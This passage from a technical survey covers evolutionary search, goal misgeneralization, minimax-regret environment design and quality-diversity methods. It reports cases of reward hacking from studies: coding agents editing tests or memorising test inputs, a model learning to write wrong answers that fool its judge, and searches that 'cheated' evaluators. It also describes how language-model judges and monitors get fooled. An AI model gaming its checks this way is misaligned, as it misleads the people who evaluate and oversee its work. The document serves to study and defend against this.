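In *interactive evolution*, the designer looks at the candidates and chooses the parents, as animal breeders do, instead of writing a criterion. Lehman recommends it against both reward hacking and side effects, because a person would notice a broken vase that no formula covers. The main obstacle is fatigue, since the work is monotonous. A search with 1,000 rounds of 100 candidates requires 100,000 judgements, which take about 278 hours at ten seconds each. Some systems spread the work over many volunteers, but the volunteers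 may not be selecting for the same thing.

When people select agents by hurried judgement, that judgement is the selection criterion, and the search can exploit it. In Lehman's example, a cleaning robot selected by people who only glance at the room might do best by hiding the mess under a rug. Also, if the cheese in a maze is always in the corner, a person watching the agents cannot tell which ones seek the cheese and which ones run to the corner.

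The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve left the selection of individual programs to the evaluator and revised the evaluator between runs. Typically they started a short experiment, watched its scores and constructions, found the loophole and restarted with a stricter criterion. A language model also reviewed each set-up for known loopholes before the search began. This caught common problems, but new hacks still appeared during the runs. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." This method uses human attention efficiently, but it depends on an expert who can recognize a false success. Failures during the trial runs must also be harmless, as they are for a geometry program but may not be for a robot.

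### Learned and artificial judges

The reward model of human-feedback training, also called a preference model, can take over from tired people. In the usual version it is a function *r*, fitted to people's choices so that the probability of preferring candidate *a* to candidate *b* is

P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))))

If one candidate's *r* is 1 higher than another's, people should prefer it 73% of the time. But *r* is reliable only for candidates similar to the ones people compared, and selection moves the population away from those. If nobody has compared an agent that avoids marked squares everywhere with one that avoids them only near the start, where people tend to look, *r* may be about the same for both. The designer therefore needs to collect new comparisons as the population changes. Lehman points to existing methods that evaluate most candidates with a learned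 model and choose carefully which ones get the more demanding evaluation.

A language model can also judge candidates directly from written instructions. It can read a program's code, so it can catch a trick that leaves no trace in the output. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems where it was easy to cheat, for example by editing the tests. A language-model judge detected unambiguous cheating very well, and hidden tests added little. These results may not hold for large programs. One agent in the study by Zhao and colleagues passed the visible tests with a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. Subtler failures, where features work alone but not together, leave no single suspicious line for a judge to find.

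Judges are also useful for screening candidates before a more demanding test. Lange, Sun and colleagues tuned three language-model verifiers to predict whether a new kernel would fail to compile, misuse memory or give wrong numbers. The verifiers were 73% to 82% accurate on balanced sets of 30 kernels. When they chose which kernels to test on real hardware, the share of valid kernels rose from 55–70% to 80–85% for one class of operations. That accuracy is good enough here because the hardware test catches the verifiers' mistakes, but it would be much too low for a judge that made the final decision.

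When the judge does make the final decision, the search selects for whatever persuades it. The prompt mutation in Wahi's production system, for example, won approval by copying the judge's vocabulary. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows the whole course of such a failure, though in a model trained by gradients rather than by selection among candidates. The reward came from a second model, which judged each solution by answering questions about it. Accuracy on reasoning problems first improved strongly, then fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The trained model had learned to write wrong solutions that made the judge answer "Yes", apparently by exploiting the judge's general tendency to agree.

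Asking a model to criticize its own work has given mixed results. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, it reduced hacking on kernels by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but had no consistent effect on the algorithm problems and sometimes increased hacking. A separate judge that takes no part in selection seems more promising. The experiments in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) used a cheaper model to score prompts during optimization and generally a stronger one to measure what the optimization had achieved. If the first score rises while the second falls, that is evidence of hacking. The stronger judge is useful only if its scores don't influence which candidates survive, and they do influence this if the designer keeps restarting the search until both scores are good.

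In the meta-evaluation experiment, known correct answers for as few as 1% of the problems were enough to keep training stable. A small number of reliable checks could also help in an evolutionary search, but how much they help depends on which agents the designer checks. Suppose 10 of 10,000 maze agents exploit a flaw that makes them score higher than all the others, and the designer has time to examine only 100 agents closely. The 100 highest scorers would include all ten exploits, while a random sample of 100 would have about a 10% chance of including even one.

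## Choosing the environments

A selection criterion can distinguish two goals only in situations where they lead to different behaviour. If the cheese is always in the corner, the criterion cannot distinguish agents that seek cheese from agents that run to the corner. Similarly, if no marked square ever lies on the shortest route to the cheese, an agent that avoids marked squares makes the same moves as one that never notices them. The designer's choice of mazes therefore determines which goals selection can distinguish.

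The separating mazes, those with the cheese away from the corner, are usually rare rather than absent. Suppose each agent runs its own random set of twenty mazes and the top-scoring tenth of agents reproduce. In each separating maze, a cheese-seeker collects one more piece than a corner-runner. Scores otherwise follow a normal distribution with a variance of 8, as in the heritability example, and cheese-seekers start out rare.

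| Share of mazes with the cheese away from the corner | Extra offspring of cheese-seekers | Generations to grow from 1% to half the population |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | about 7 |
| 1% | 16% | about 31 |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | about 300 |

The last row is optimistic because it leaves out mutation. If mutation turns 5% of the cheese-seekers' offspring into corner-runners, cheese-seekers die out whenever fewer than about one maze in 300 separates the two goals.

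A designer who suspects that agents are running to the corner can move the cheese. Proxy goals that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with, because the designer doesn't know which mazes would expose them. One approach is to let the environments evolve along with the agents. Another is to look for environments where an agent does much worse than it could.

### Environments that evolve with the agents

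*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a predecessor of POET, minimal criterion coevolution, in which mazes and maze-solving networks evolve together. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. In a single run, the mazes grew more complex and the networks kept solving them. But a network that has solved a maze gains no reproductive advantage by solving it better, and the program discards any maze slightly too hard for every current network, even if one of them could soon learn it. The rule also permits a wide range of goals. A network that heads for the corner rather than the cheese can still reproduce as long as one maze it can solve has its cheese in the corner.

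POET adds optimization within each environment. It keeps a list of pairs, each with one environment and one agent. In the experiments, the environments were two-dimensional obstacle courses and the agents were small networks that controlled a two-legged walker. The list begins with a flat course and a network with random weights. The program then repeats four steps.

1. Mutate environments. At intervals, the program picks courses whose agents score at least 200 and makes up to 512 altered copies. It changes the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, or the roughness of the ground.
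2. Filter them. A new course must meet a *minimal criterion*: the agent that starts on it must score between 50 and 300, so that the course is neither too hard nor too easy. The program gives priority to the most novel courses and retires the oldest ones when the list is full.
3. Optimize agents. Each agent improves on its own course through evolution strategies, with 512 noisy copies per step.
4. Transfer agents. At intervals, the program tries each agent on the other courses, both as it is and after one optimization step. If a visitor outscores the resident agent, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

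POET uses mutation and selection for the environments, evolution strategies for each agent, and selection again when agents transfer between environments. No part of it computes a gradient through the network. The agents were walkers that gained points for moving forward and lost a few for tilting or using force. A fall cost 100 points and ended the run. A course counted as solved when the walker reached the end with a score of at least 230.

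POET created and solved obstacle courses that other methods could not solve. Wang and colleagues took three of them, with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps, and ran evolution strategies directly on each, five times from random weights. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacles, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. Wang and colleagues also trained walkers on a sequence of gradually harder courses leading up to POET's, using as much computation as POET had. This often worked for the easiest of three difficulty classes but not for the two harder ones. When they switched off transfer between courses, POET solved no courses in the hardest class. With transfer on, about half of the attempts to replace a course's resident agent with one from another course succeeded.

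In one POET lineage, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along without standing up. POET mutated its course into one with small stumps, where a copy of the walker kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump. This copy then transferred back to the flat course and eventually scored 349 there, while the walker that had trained only on flat ground reached 309 with the same amount of computation. An agent's habits can come from any earlier course in its lineage, so a maze designer could route lineages through mazes where the cheese isn't in the corner.

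However, POET in its current form would not reliably do this. It optimizes each agent on one course at a time, and in a single maze "go to the cheese" and "go to this spot" produce the same behavior. Wang and colleagues suggest compound environments that add up scores from several courses, which would help. The minimal criterion is a more serious obstacle. If every agent runs to the corner, they all score zero in a maze with the cheese elsewhere, and the program rejects that maze as too hard. The filter cannot distinguish a lost agent from one that goes competently to the wrong place. Small mutations to the maze may avoid this problem, because an agent that runs to the corner will sometimes pick up cheese one square away.

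*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) changed how the program measures novelty. Original POET compared courses by features such as stump height. The enhanced version runs all current and archived agents on a new course, caps very low and very high scores, and converts the results to ranks. A course is novel if it ranks the agents differently from the most similar courses so far. Because this measure doesn't depend on features such as stumps or gaps, a small evolving network could now generate terrain with far more varied shapes. Transfer also became stricter, since an agent from another course now has to beat the best of the resident agent's last five scores, both before and after an optimization step.

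On the old courses, the new novelty measure needed 82% more computation to produce the same range of difficulty, while the stricter transfer rule reduced computation by about 20%. To measure progress, Wang and colleagues counted environments that were neither too hard nor too easy for all agents up to that point and that some agent later solved. Original POET's count stopped rising after about 20,000 iterations, while Enhanced POET's was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000.

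Ranking the agents could help a designer find mazes that separate the intended goal from the proxy goal, even without knowing what the proxy is. If the population contains both cheese-seekers and corner-runners, moving the cheese reverses their order, which makes the maze novel. If it contains only corner-runners, they all tie at the lower cap, and the maze does not stand out as novel.

### Regret

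*Regret* is the gap between the best return an agent could get in an environment and the return it does get, where the return is its total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

Regret(π, θ) = U(π*_θ, θ) − U(π, θ)

Here θ is the environment, or level, π is the agent's policy, π*_θ is the best policy for that level, and U is the expected return. If reaching the cheese is worth 1 point, a corner-runner has a regret of 1 in a maze with reachable cheese elsewhere, and 0 in a maze where walls cut off the cheese, because no agent could do better. Regret therefore distinguishes between these two cases, which POET's minimal criterion doesn't do.

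*Unsupervised environment design* uses regret to choose training levels. It treats training as a game in which a level generator maximizes regret and the agent minimizes it:

min_π max_θ Regret(π, θ)

If the game reaches an equilibrium, and the rewards meet certain conditions, the agent can solve every solvable level. The generator usually has to estimate regret, since nobody knows the best policy. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, describe the main methods:

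- PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the first. Its estimate of regret is the antagonist's return minus the first agent's. Reinforcement learning trains the generator to increase this difference.
- Prioritized level replay (PLR) generates levels at random, estimates the agent's regret on each and stores the highest-scoring ones. It alternates between trying new levels and replaying stored ones.
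- ACCEL does the same but also makes random edits to stored levels. Mutation and selection thus produce the levels, while gradient descent typically trains the agent.

PAIRED can fail to detect a wrong goal that both of its agents share. If the antagonist also runs to the corner, both agents fail when the cheese moves, so the estimated regret is zero.

### What minimax regret guarantees

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues apply this idea to proxy goals in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than *C*. A share α of the levels is distinguishing during training, and a larger share β is distinguishing in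 deployment, with the rest non-distinguishing. The most dangerous case is when α is near zero and β is near one.

The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average return. Let V(π; Λ) be the expected return of policy π on a distribution of levels Λ, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Real training rarely finds the exact optimum, so assume it finds some policy within ε of it. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that optimally pursues the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies both

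V(π; Λ_train) ≥ max V(·; Λ_train) − ε  and  V(π; Λ_deploy) < max V(·; Λ_deploy) − β*C*

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. In training it loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α, which is too small to rule it out. In deployment it loses more than *C* on a share β of the levels. For example, if one training maze in 100 is distinguishing and training stops within 0.02 of the optimum, training may produce a corner-runner. With β = 0.9 and *C* = 0.5, it loses more than 0.45 on average in deployment. The theorem shows only that this can happen. How often it happens depends on which policies the training method tends to find.

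The second theorem concerns training that minimizes the worst-case regret. Let G(π; Λ) be the expected regret. If π comes within ε of the lowest achievable worst case,

max_Λ G(π; Λ) ≤ min_π′ max_Λ G(π′; Λ) + ε

then

V(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max V(·; Λ_deploy) − ε

An agent that sees the whole maze can in principle act optimally in every maze, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on any distribution, including the one in deployment. This bound does not depend on the share α, so it doesn't matter how rare the distinguishing levels were. The designer also doesn't have to name the proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that a policy within ε of the best return under every possible shift must nearly minimize worst-case regret.

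The guarantee weakens if the agent sees only part of the maze, because then even the best policy has some unavoidable regret. It also limits only lost return, which may not prevent misbehaviour. If ε is 0.05 and crossing a marked square reduces the return by 0.01, an agent can cross several marked squares in every maze and stay within the limit. To rule that out, the designer would need a much larger penalty or a hard constraint.

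### Results in three maze tasks

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory on three tasks in 13-by-13 mazes. They trained all agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard gradient-based reinforcement learning method, and varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share that random training needed |
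|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | about 10% |

Random training, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, produced agents that pursued the proxy goal when the share was below the figure in the last column. These agents were competent, since they did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal on distinguishing levels, although nobody had rewarded that goal.

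PLR and ACCEL generally worked at much lower shares. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods produced correct behaviour at 1%, and some at lower shares. They worked by raising the proportion of distinguishing levels among those the agent trained on. In Cheese on a Dish, 1.5 billion steps of random training were less effective at low shares than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

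The results depended heavily on how accurately regret was estimated. One version subtracted the agent's current average return from the highest return any attempt at that level had achieved. Another replaced that highest return with the true maximum, which a program calculated from the layout. In Keys and Chests, this meant comparing 21,600 possible orders of collection for each level. With the true maximum, ACCEL was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero. With the highest return so far, it did worse than random training in Keys and Chests. When chests were scarce, agents seldom opened them all by luck, so the estimate was too low on the levels that mattered, and ACCEL's edits produced more of the wrong levels.

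Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing the levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels stored this way were unsolvable at most of the shares tested, and the agents failed even on ordinary levels.

A further experiment may explain why one task needed fewer distinguishing levels than the others. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input normally showed the dish in six layers and the cheese in one. When both appeared in one layer, even random training was fairly robust. Adding layers for the dish made random training much more likely to produce agents that sought the dish, but had little effect on the regret-based methods. Agents seem to adopt whichever goal is easier to perceive, and well-chosen levels can partly counteract this.

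These results depend on two conditions that a designer has to check. One is that the generator can produce distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls but not the cheese, so if it started with no distinguishing levels, it could never create one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even without distinguishing levels at the start. The choice of permitted edits can therefore matter as much as the regret estimate.

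The other condition is that the reward is correct in rare levels, because regret-based methods concentrate on them. Suppose a bug in one maze gives 1,000 points for touching a certain wall. Random training would seldom encounter the bug. But an agent that solves the maze as intended has a regret of nearly 1,000, so a regret-based generator keeps returning to that maze, and agents mainly learn to touch the wall.

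### Estimates that miss the wrong goal

Outside simple mazes, a designer can rarely calculate regret exactly. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined two common estimates. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which an agent does better than it expected. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the agent's expected return on a level from the highest return it has had there. On 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task, both estimates tended to follow the agent's success rate instead of its regret, so training often returned to levels the agent had already mastered.

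Rutherford and colleagues propose choosing levels by *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level. Learnability is highest at p = 0.5 and zero for levels the agent always or never solves. Agents trained this way did better on their worst levels than agents trained with PLR, ACCEL or random levels. A score close to true regret worked just as well when restricted to solvable levels. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts learnability for similar reasons.

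Mead and colleagues keep regret but estimate it differently. Their estimate rises when an agent reaches a position from which it expects a high return and then does badly. They also have the generator build each level while the agent explores it, so that the generator gets feedback on each part. Together, the changes consistently outperformed earlier methods, especially in large environments. They were interested in rare, hard levels, such as mazes where a locked door blocks the only route until the agent finds a key. Because an agent can overestimate its return on an impossible level, they set the score of any level it has never solved to zero.

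That precaution makes sense for teaching skills, but it can hide a wrong goal. The table below shows how different measures score five mazes for a corner-runner, if reaching the cheese is worth 1 point.

| Maze | Success rate | True regret | Learnability | Highest return so far minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, easy route | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese in the corner, hard route | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
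| Cheese elsewhere, sometimes found by accident | 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Cheese elsewhere, never found | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese behind solid walls | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only true regret ranks the fourth maze first. The other two measures give it the same score as the impossible maze, and so, in effect, does POET's minimal criterion. Learnability also scores the hard corner maze five times higher than the third maze, so selecting mazes by learnability would improve the agent's navigation before its goal. The problem is worst for a very competent corner-runner, which makes few accidental detours. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that researchers had not yet studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization, and these figures are a reason to test it before relying on it.

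A designer can often avoid the problem by supplying a reference solution. For the maze agents, a short path-finding program that walks to the cheese would show which mazes are solvable and what return is possible. The program could replace PAIRED's antagonist, which might learn the same proxy goal as the agent being trained. If no program can solve the task, a person could demonstrate solutions to a sample of the levels that agents never solve.

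### The order of environments

The order in which agents train in environments can matter, as well as the mix. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used PPO to train agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They then trained some of the agents on a second object. They tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 combinations, and recorded which object it reached first. The choices were fairly consistent. After fitting one score per object, they could predict the more frequent choice in about 90% of the combinations left out of the fitting.

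Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences substantially.

This suggests a risk in starting with easy environments, as POET does. If the early mazes all have cheese in the corner, agents may come to value the corner. Later mazes where the cheese is usually still there would strengthen that preference and slow the agents' learning about cheese. It seems safer to move the cheese around from the start and make the early mazes easy in other ways, such as by using fewer walls or shorter routes. But Brown and Young studied visible features and gradient training, so location could affect an evolving lineage differently.

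### Environments written by language models

A language model that writes environments as code can produce a much wider range of them than a generator with fixed parameters, which is limited to the kinds of level its designer thought of. *Octax* (2025) describes a seven-step process in which a language model writes small arcade games for CHIP-8, a very simple game platform. Agents trained with PPO earned returns of 10, 9 and 8 on games at three levels of difficulty, and learned more slowly on the harder ones. *SimWorld Studio* (2026) uses a coding agent to build environments for agents with simulated bodies.

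A maze designer might use a language model because it could move the cheese, hide it or put a second piece behind a door without anyone listing those changes in advance. But if all the model's examples have cheese in the corner, it might never move the cheese. Some systems also use a model of what people find interesting to filter the tasks, which affects their variety. The designer could run a small set of scripted agents, each pursuing a different suspected proxy goal, through every batch of generated mazes. If the agent that runs to the corner scores as well as the one that seeks the cheese, the batch cannot distinguish between those two goals.

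A correct reward also matters more when a model generates the environment's code. *Octax* reports that language models helped identify the score and the end of the game in existing games' code. If the same model writes the maze and its scoring rule, an error in the rule can affect every agent trained there, and a regret-based generator may favor mazes that trigger it. As with evolved programs, the scoring should be outside the model's control, so the model should change only the layout.

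### When the agents evolve

The two theorems compare policies regardless of how they were found, so they apply to evolved networks as well as gradient-trained ones. However, the assumption that the search comes close to the lowest worst-case regret may not hold for evolution. POET is close to a test without gradients through the network, because it evolved its environments and used evolution strategies for its agents. But Wang and colleagues measured how well the walkers crossed obstacles, and did not set up a proxy goal that the walkers could learn instead of the intended one. A direct test would repeat the three maze tasks with mutation and selection in place of PPO, using the same shares of distinguishing levels.

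Using a regret-based generator should bring some benefit. In the example at the start, cheese-seekers died out when fewer than one maze in 300 separated the goals. If the generator raised that share from 0.1% to 5%, their advantage would rise from 1.5% to 89%, which is far more than they lose to mutation. Selection can use this advantage only if the population contains some cheese-seekers or mutations produce them, whereas gradient descent can adjust a corner-runner's weights as long as the agent sometimes finds the cheese.

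The designer must also decide how to use regret in the loop. If all candidates run through the same mazes, ranking them by regret gives the same order as ranking them by score, because the best possible return is the same for all of them. Regret then matters only for choosing the mazes. If candidates run through different mazes, subtracting the best possible return corrects for some candidates getting easier mazes, which raises heritability.

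Selecting directly on the worst case is less useful than the theorem might suggest. Agents that collect 14 to 17 pieces of cheese in twenty mazes all fail in at least one maze, so they all have a worst-case regret of 1 and selection can't rank them. It is better to group the mazes, for example by which quarter of the maze contains the cheese, and score each agent by its average regret in its worst group. An agent that always runs to the same corner then does badly in three of the four groups, no matter how many mazes have cheese in that corner.

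With a population, the designer must also choose whose regret guides the generator. If it uses the population's average, a maze with the cheese away from the corner has a regret near 1 when nearly all the agents are corner-runners, but only about 0.01 when 1% are. The generator then moves on to other mazes, and selection against corner-runners weakens. Mutation can make them more common again, until the average regret rises enough for the generator to return to such mazes. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes a similar coupling in gradient-based training, where the agent's behaviour determines the next levels and those levels change the agent. The designer can limit these swings by reserving a fixed share of each generation's mazes, such as 5%, for separating mazes found so far.

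## Choosing the diversity measure and the source of variation

Selection can only act on the agents that a search produces. The diversity measure and the variation operator largely determine which agents those are.

### A grid that keeps the best of each kind

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, the simplest widely used form of quality-diversity search. The maze designer chooses a performance measure, such as the amount of cheese collected in twenty mazes, and a behaviour descriptor with two features, such as the number of marked squares crossed and the typical length of the agent's routes. Dividing each feature into three ranges gives a grid of nine cells.

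1. Generate a batch of random networks, run them through the mazes and place each in the cell that matches its behaviour. If several belong in the same cell, keep the one with the most cheese.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a mutated copy of its network.
3. Run the copy through the mazes to find its performance and its cell.
4. If that cell is empty, or its occupant collected less cheese, put the copy there. Otherwise discard the copy.
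5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the computing budget runs out.

After some time the grid might look like this, with the amount of cheese in each cell:

| Marked squares crossed | Short routes | Medium routes | Long routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty | 12 | 10 |
| 1–3 | 13 | 14 | 11 |
| 4 or more | 20 | 16 | empty |

Suppose a mutated copy of the agent with 14 pieces collects 13, crosses no marked squares and takes medium routes. The copy replaces the top-row agent with 12 pieces, even though the copy's parent broke the rule. Such moves between cells are one of the method's strengths. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for the cells than a separate search for each cell did.

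The danger is in the bottom row, where the agent that collects 20 pieces and tramples marked squares competes only with other tramplers that take short routes, so no careful agent can ever displace it. The program also keeps trying to improve it, because two of the seven filled cells are in the bottom row and about 29% of parents therefore come from there. If the grid had a separate row for each number of crossings from zero to nine, nine-tenths of it would be reserved for rule-breakers.

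A penalty doesn't solve this if each row holds a single number of crossings, because every agent in a cell loses the same number of points and the ranking within the cell stays the same, whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000. For a penalty to work, the designer has to leave crossings out of the descriptor, so that agents with different numbers of crossings compete for the same cells. A hard constraint also works, but it removes useful parents such as the one with 14 pieces. A compromise is to let agents that break the rule reproduce during the search and bar them from use afterwards. They may then be useful as a collection of known failures. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses quality-diversity search for a related purpose, to find many different faults in trained policies.

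A well-chosen descriptor can also keep agents with the intended goal in the archive. If the designer adds a few mazes with the cheese away from the corner and uses the amount of cheese collected in them as a descriptor, cheese-seekers and corner-runners occupy different cells. A single cheese-seeker can then survive however many corner-runners the search produces. Under ordinary selection, cheese-seekers died out when too few mazes distinguished the two goals. Corner-runners also stay in the archive, so the designer still has to choose the right agent from it at the end.

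### Finding good candidates without trying bad ones

Excluding rule-breaking candidates after the search is enough if they can do no harm during evaluation. That is true in a simulated maze, but a physical robot that drives into a wall during evaluation has already damaged itself. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore propose a benchmark called *selective discovery*. The search receives lists of wanted and unwanted niches, and must find high-scoring candidates for every wanted niche without ever discovering one for an unwanted niche. It controls what it discovers mainly by choosing which archive members reproduce.

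They suggest building this on an existing MAP-Elites system that evolves images, with a niche for each category that an image classifier recognizes. The search might use how the categories are related in meaning to avoid the unwanted ones. They also suggest a simpler version for novelty search, where the goal is to find as many new robot policies as possible without evaluating one that hits a wall. This version is stricter in one respect, since even an incompetent policy counts as a failure if it hits a wall.

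In the maze grid, the top row could be the wanted list and the bottom row the unwanted one, but the program can determine which cell an agent belongs to only by running it. Suppose the strict rule applies and 2% of the offspring of top-row parents land in the bottom row, compared with 20% for middle-row parents. Using only top-row parents cuts the risk tenfold, but 1,000 evaluations would still produce about 20 tramplers. To have a 90% chance of producing none, the designer would have to reduce the risk to about one in 9,500 per candidate.

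The method in *Monte Carlo Elites* (Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2021) could help. It treats the choice of parent as a bandit problem, favouring parents whose offspring often survive while still trying parents it has seldom used. Balancing the two produced the most diverse and highest-quality archives on three test problems. For selective discovery, the designer would have to change what counts as success, because an offspring that reaches an empty cell always survives, and rewarding survival would draw the search towards unwanted cells that are still empty.

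Another approach is to predict behaviour before running the candidate. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) combines MAP-Elites with a surrogate, a fast model that replaces some of the real evaluations. If a surrogate caught 99% of the tramplers among the offspring of top-row parents, 1,000 evaluations would still have an 18% chance of including at least one trampler. The surrogate would also need examples of trampling to learn from, which might come from a simulator or old records.

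Ecoffet and colleagues proposed the benchmark without running it, and it is unclear whether anyone has run it since. Researchers built the methods above to make searches faster or more thorough, so the results provide little evidence of how well these methods would avoid a forbidden region.

### Learning what counts as different

A designer can count crossings, but many differences between agents are hard to write as a formula. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn the descriptor from judgements of similarity. A person sees three candidates and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. Gradient descent then trains a projection that gives each candidate a position *z* in a space with few dimensions, using the loss

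max(0, *m* + D(*z*₁, *z*₂) − D(*z*₁, *z*₃))

when the person has chosen the second. D is distance and *m* is a safety margin. Suppose the first two maze agents both go round marked squares, while the first and third both end up in the same corner. If the person considers the first two more alike, but the projection puts them 0.8 apart and the first and third only 0.5 apart, then with a margin of 0.1 the loss is 0.4. Training changes the projection until the second agent is closer than the third by at least the margin. As the search finds new kinds of candidate, the program collects more judgements and trains the projection again.

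Ding and colleagues tested this on a maze in which MAP-Elites evolved networks that steer a robot to as many different places as possible. A program used the robot's true final position to simulate the human judgements. Over the whole run, the search with the learned measure reached 51.3% of the cells in a grid of true positions, almost as many as a search that used true position as its descriptor (52.7%). But its final archive covered only 27.2% of the cells, compared with 52.6% for the other search. It had discarded many of the behaviours it found because the learned measure did not place them in separate archive cells. A cheese-seeker could be lost in the same way if the measure put it in the same cell as a corner-runner that scored slightly higher.

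The method also did well on generating images, where there was no true measure of diversity. The judgements came from a model trained on human data, and in a blind test 58.4% of users preferred the method's sets of images, while 31.9% preferred the best of a batch of ordinary samples. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a similar method that uses judgements of which two of three candidates are most alike and which two differ most. It reports that this method outperformed that of Ding and colleagues.

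A language model can supply these judgements without training on examples. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), language models write new texts from old ones, rate their quality and assign them to cells. One experiment used GPT-4 to evolve poems on a grid of five genres and five tones, rating each poem's quality from 1 to 10. The best ratings in each cell added up to 130 out of a possible 250, compared with 76 for 200 unrelated poems and 99 for repeated rewrites of one starting poem.

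That advantage depends on who does the rating. For opinion pieces and short stories, human evaluators scored the evolved collections 0.772 for combined quality and diversity, barely above the 0.767 for texts sampled from a fixed prompt. The fixed prompt's texts had a higher average quality. Human and model ratings also agreed less at the very top of the model's scale, which led the researchers to suspect reward hacking. They suggest using several judges whose errors are unrelated. Three judges that each miss 10% of bad texts would all miss only 0.1% if their errors were independent, but still 10% if they missed the same texts.

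The choice of axis also had side effects. When the researchers sorted stories about a spy and a politician by which of them was the hero, many of the stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted. Similarly, a maze designer who asks only for varied routes may get agents that take different routes but neglect the cheese.

### Asking a model what is interesting

The designer may not know which axes to choose. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) ask a language model which tasks a person would find interesting to learn next. Their main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft. They mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 dull variations, such as collecting a slightly different amount of wood, and 1,023 tasks the agent could never complete. They trained the agent with PPO, so the language model influenced only the choice of tasks.

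The program favoured tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing, then multiplied the weight of any task the model labelled boring by 0.001. The agent learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, compared with 9 when the program considered only changes in success rate and 3 when it chose tasks at random. The model did almost as well as a filter that used the researchers' definition of interesting, which suggests that it was good at recognising the kind of repetition they wanted to avoid.

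*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed the fixed list of tasks. A language model proposes a task for a simulated robot and writes code for the environment and the reward. The model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if the task adds nothing interesting. Reinforcement learning trains an agent on each remaining task. The archive and the interest check both made the tasks significantly more diverse.

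Separate generated code checks whether the agent has succeeded, and successful tasks become stepping stones for later ones. In a study with 50 participants, people agreed with its result 72.7% of the time. In one run the program recorded 16 successes. If the same rate of disagreement applied to these, people would dispute about four of them, and later tasks might build on skills the agents did not have.

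A behaviour can be interesting without being acceptable. A language model asked only whether a behaviour is interesting might well keep an agent that finds a new, perhaps clever, way to cut across marked squares. The designer could add the rule about marked squares to the question, but it seems safer to check the rule with a program and use the language model only to rank the agents that pass.

### Limiting how far offspring differ

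Whatever the archive keeps, the next candidates come from the variation operator. In a large network, random noise on every weight often destroys what the parent could do, because a few weights affect the output much more than the rest. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*, limit the damage by recording situations the parent met and measuring how much a mutation δ changes the network's response to them:

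Divergence(δ) = (1/*I*) Σᵢ Σₖ (NN(*X*ᵢ; *w*)ₖ − NN(*X*ᵢ; *w* + δ)ₖ)²

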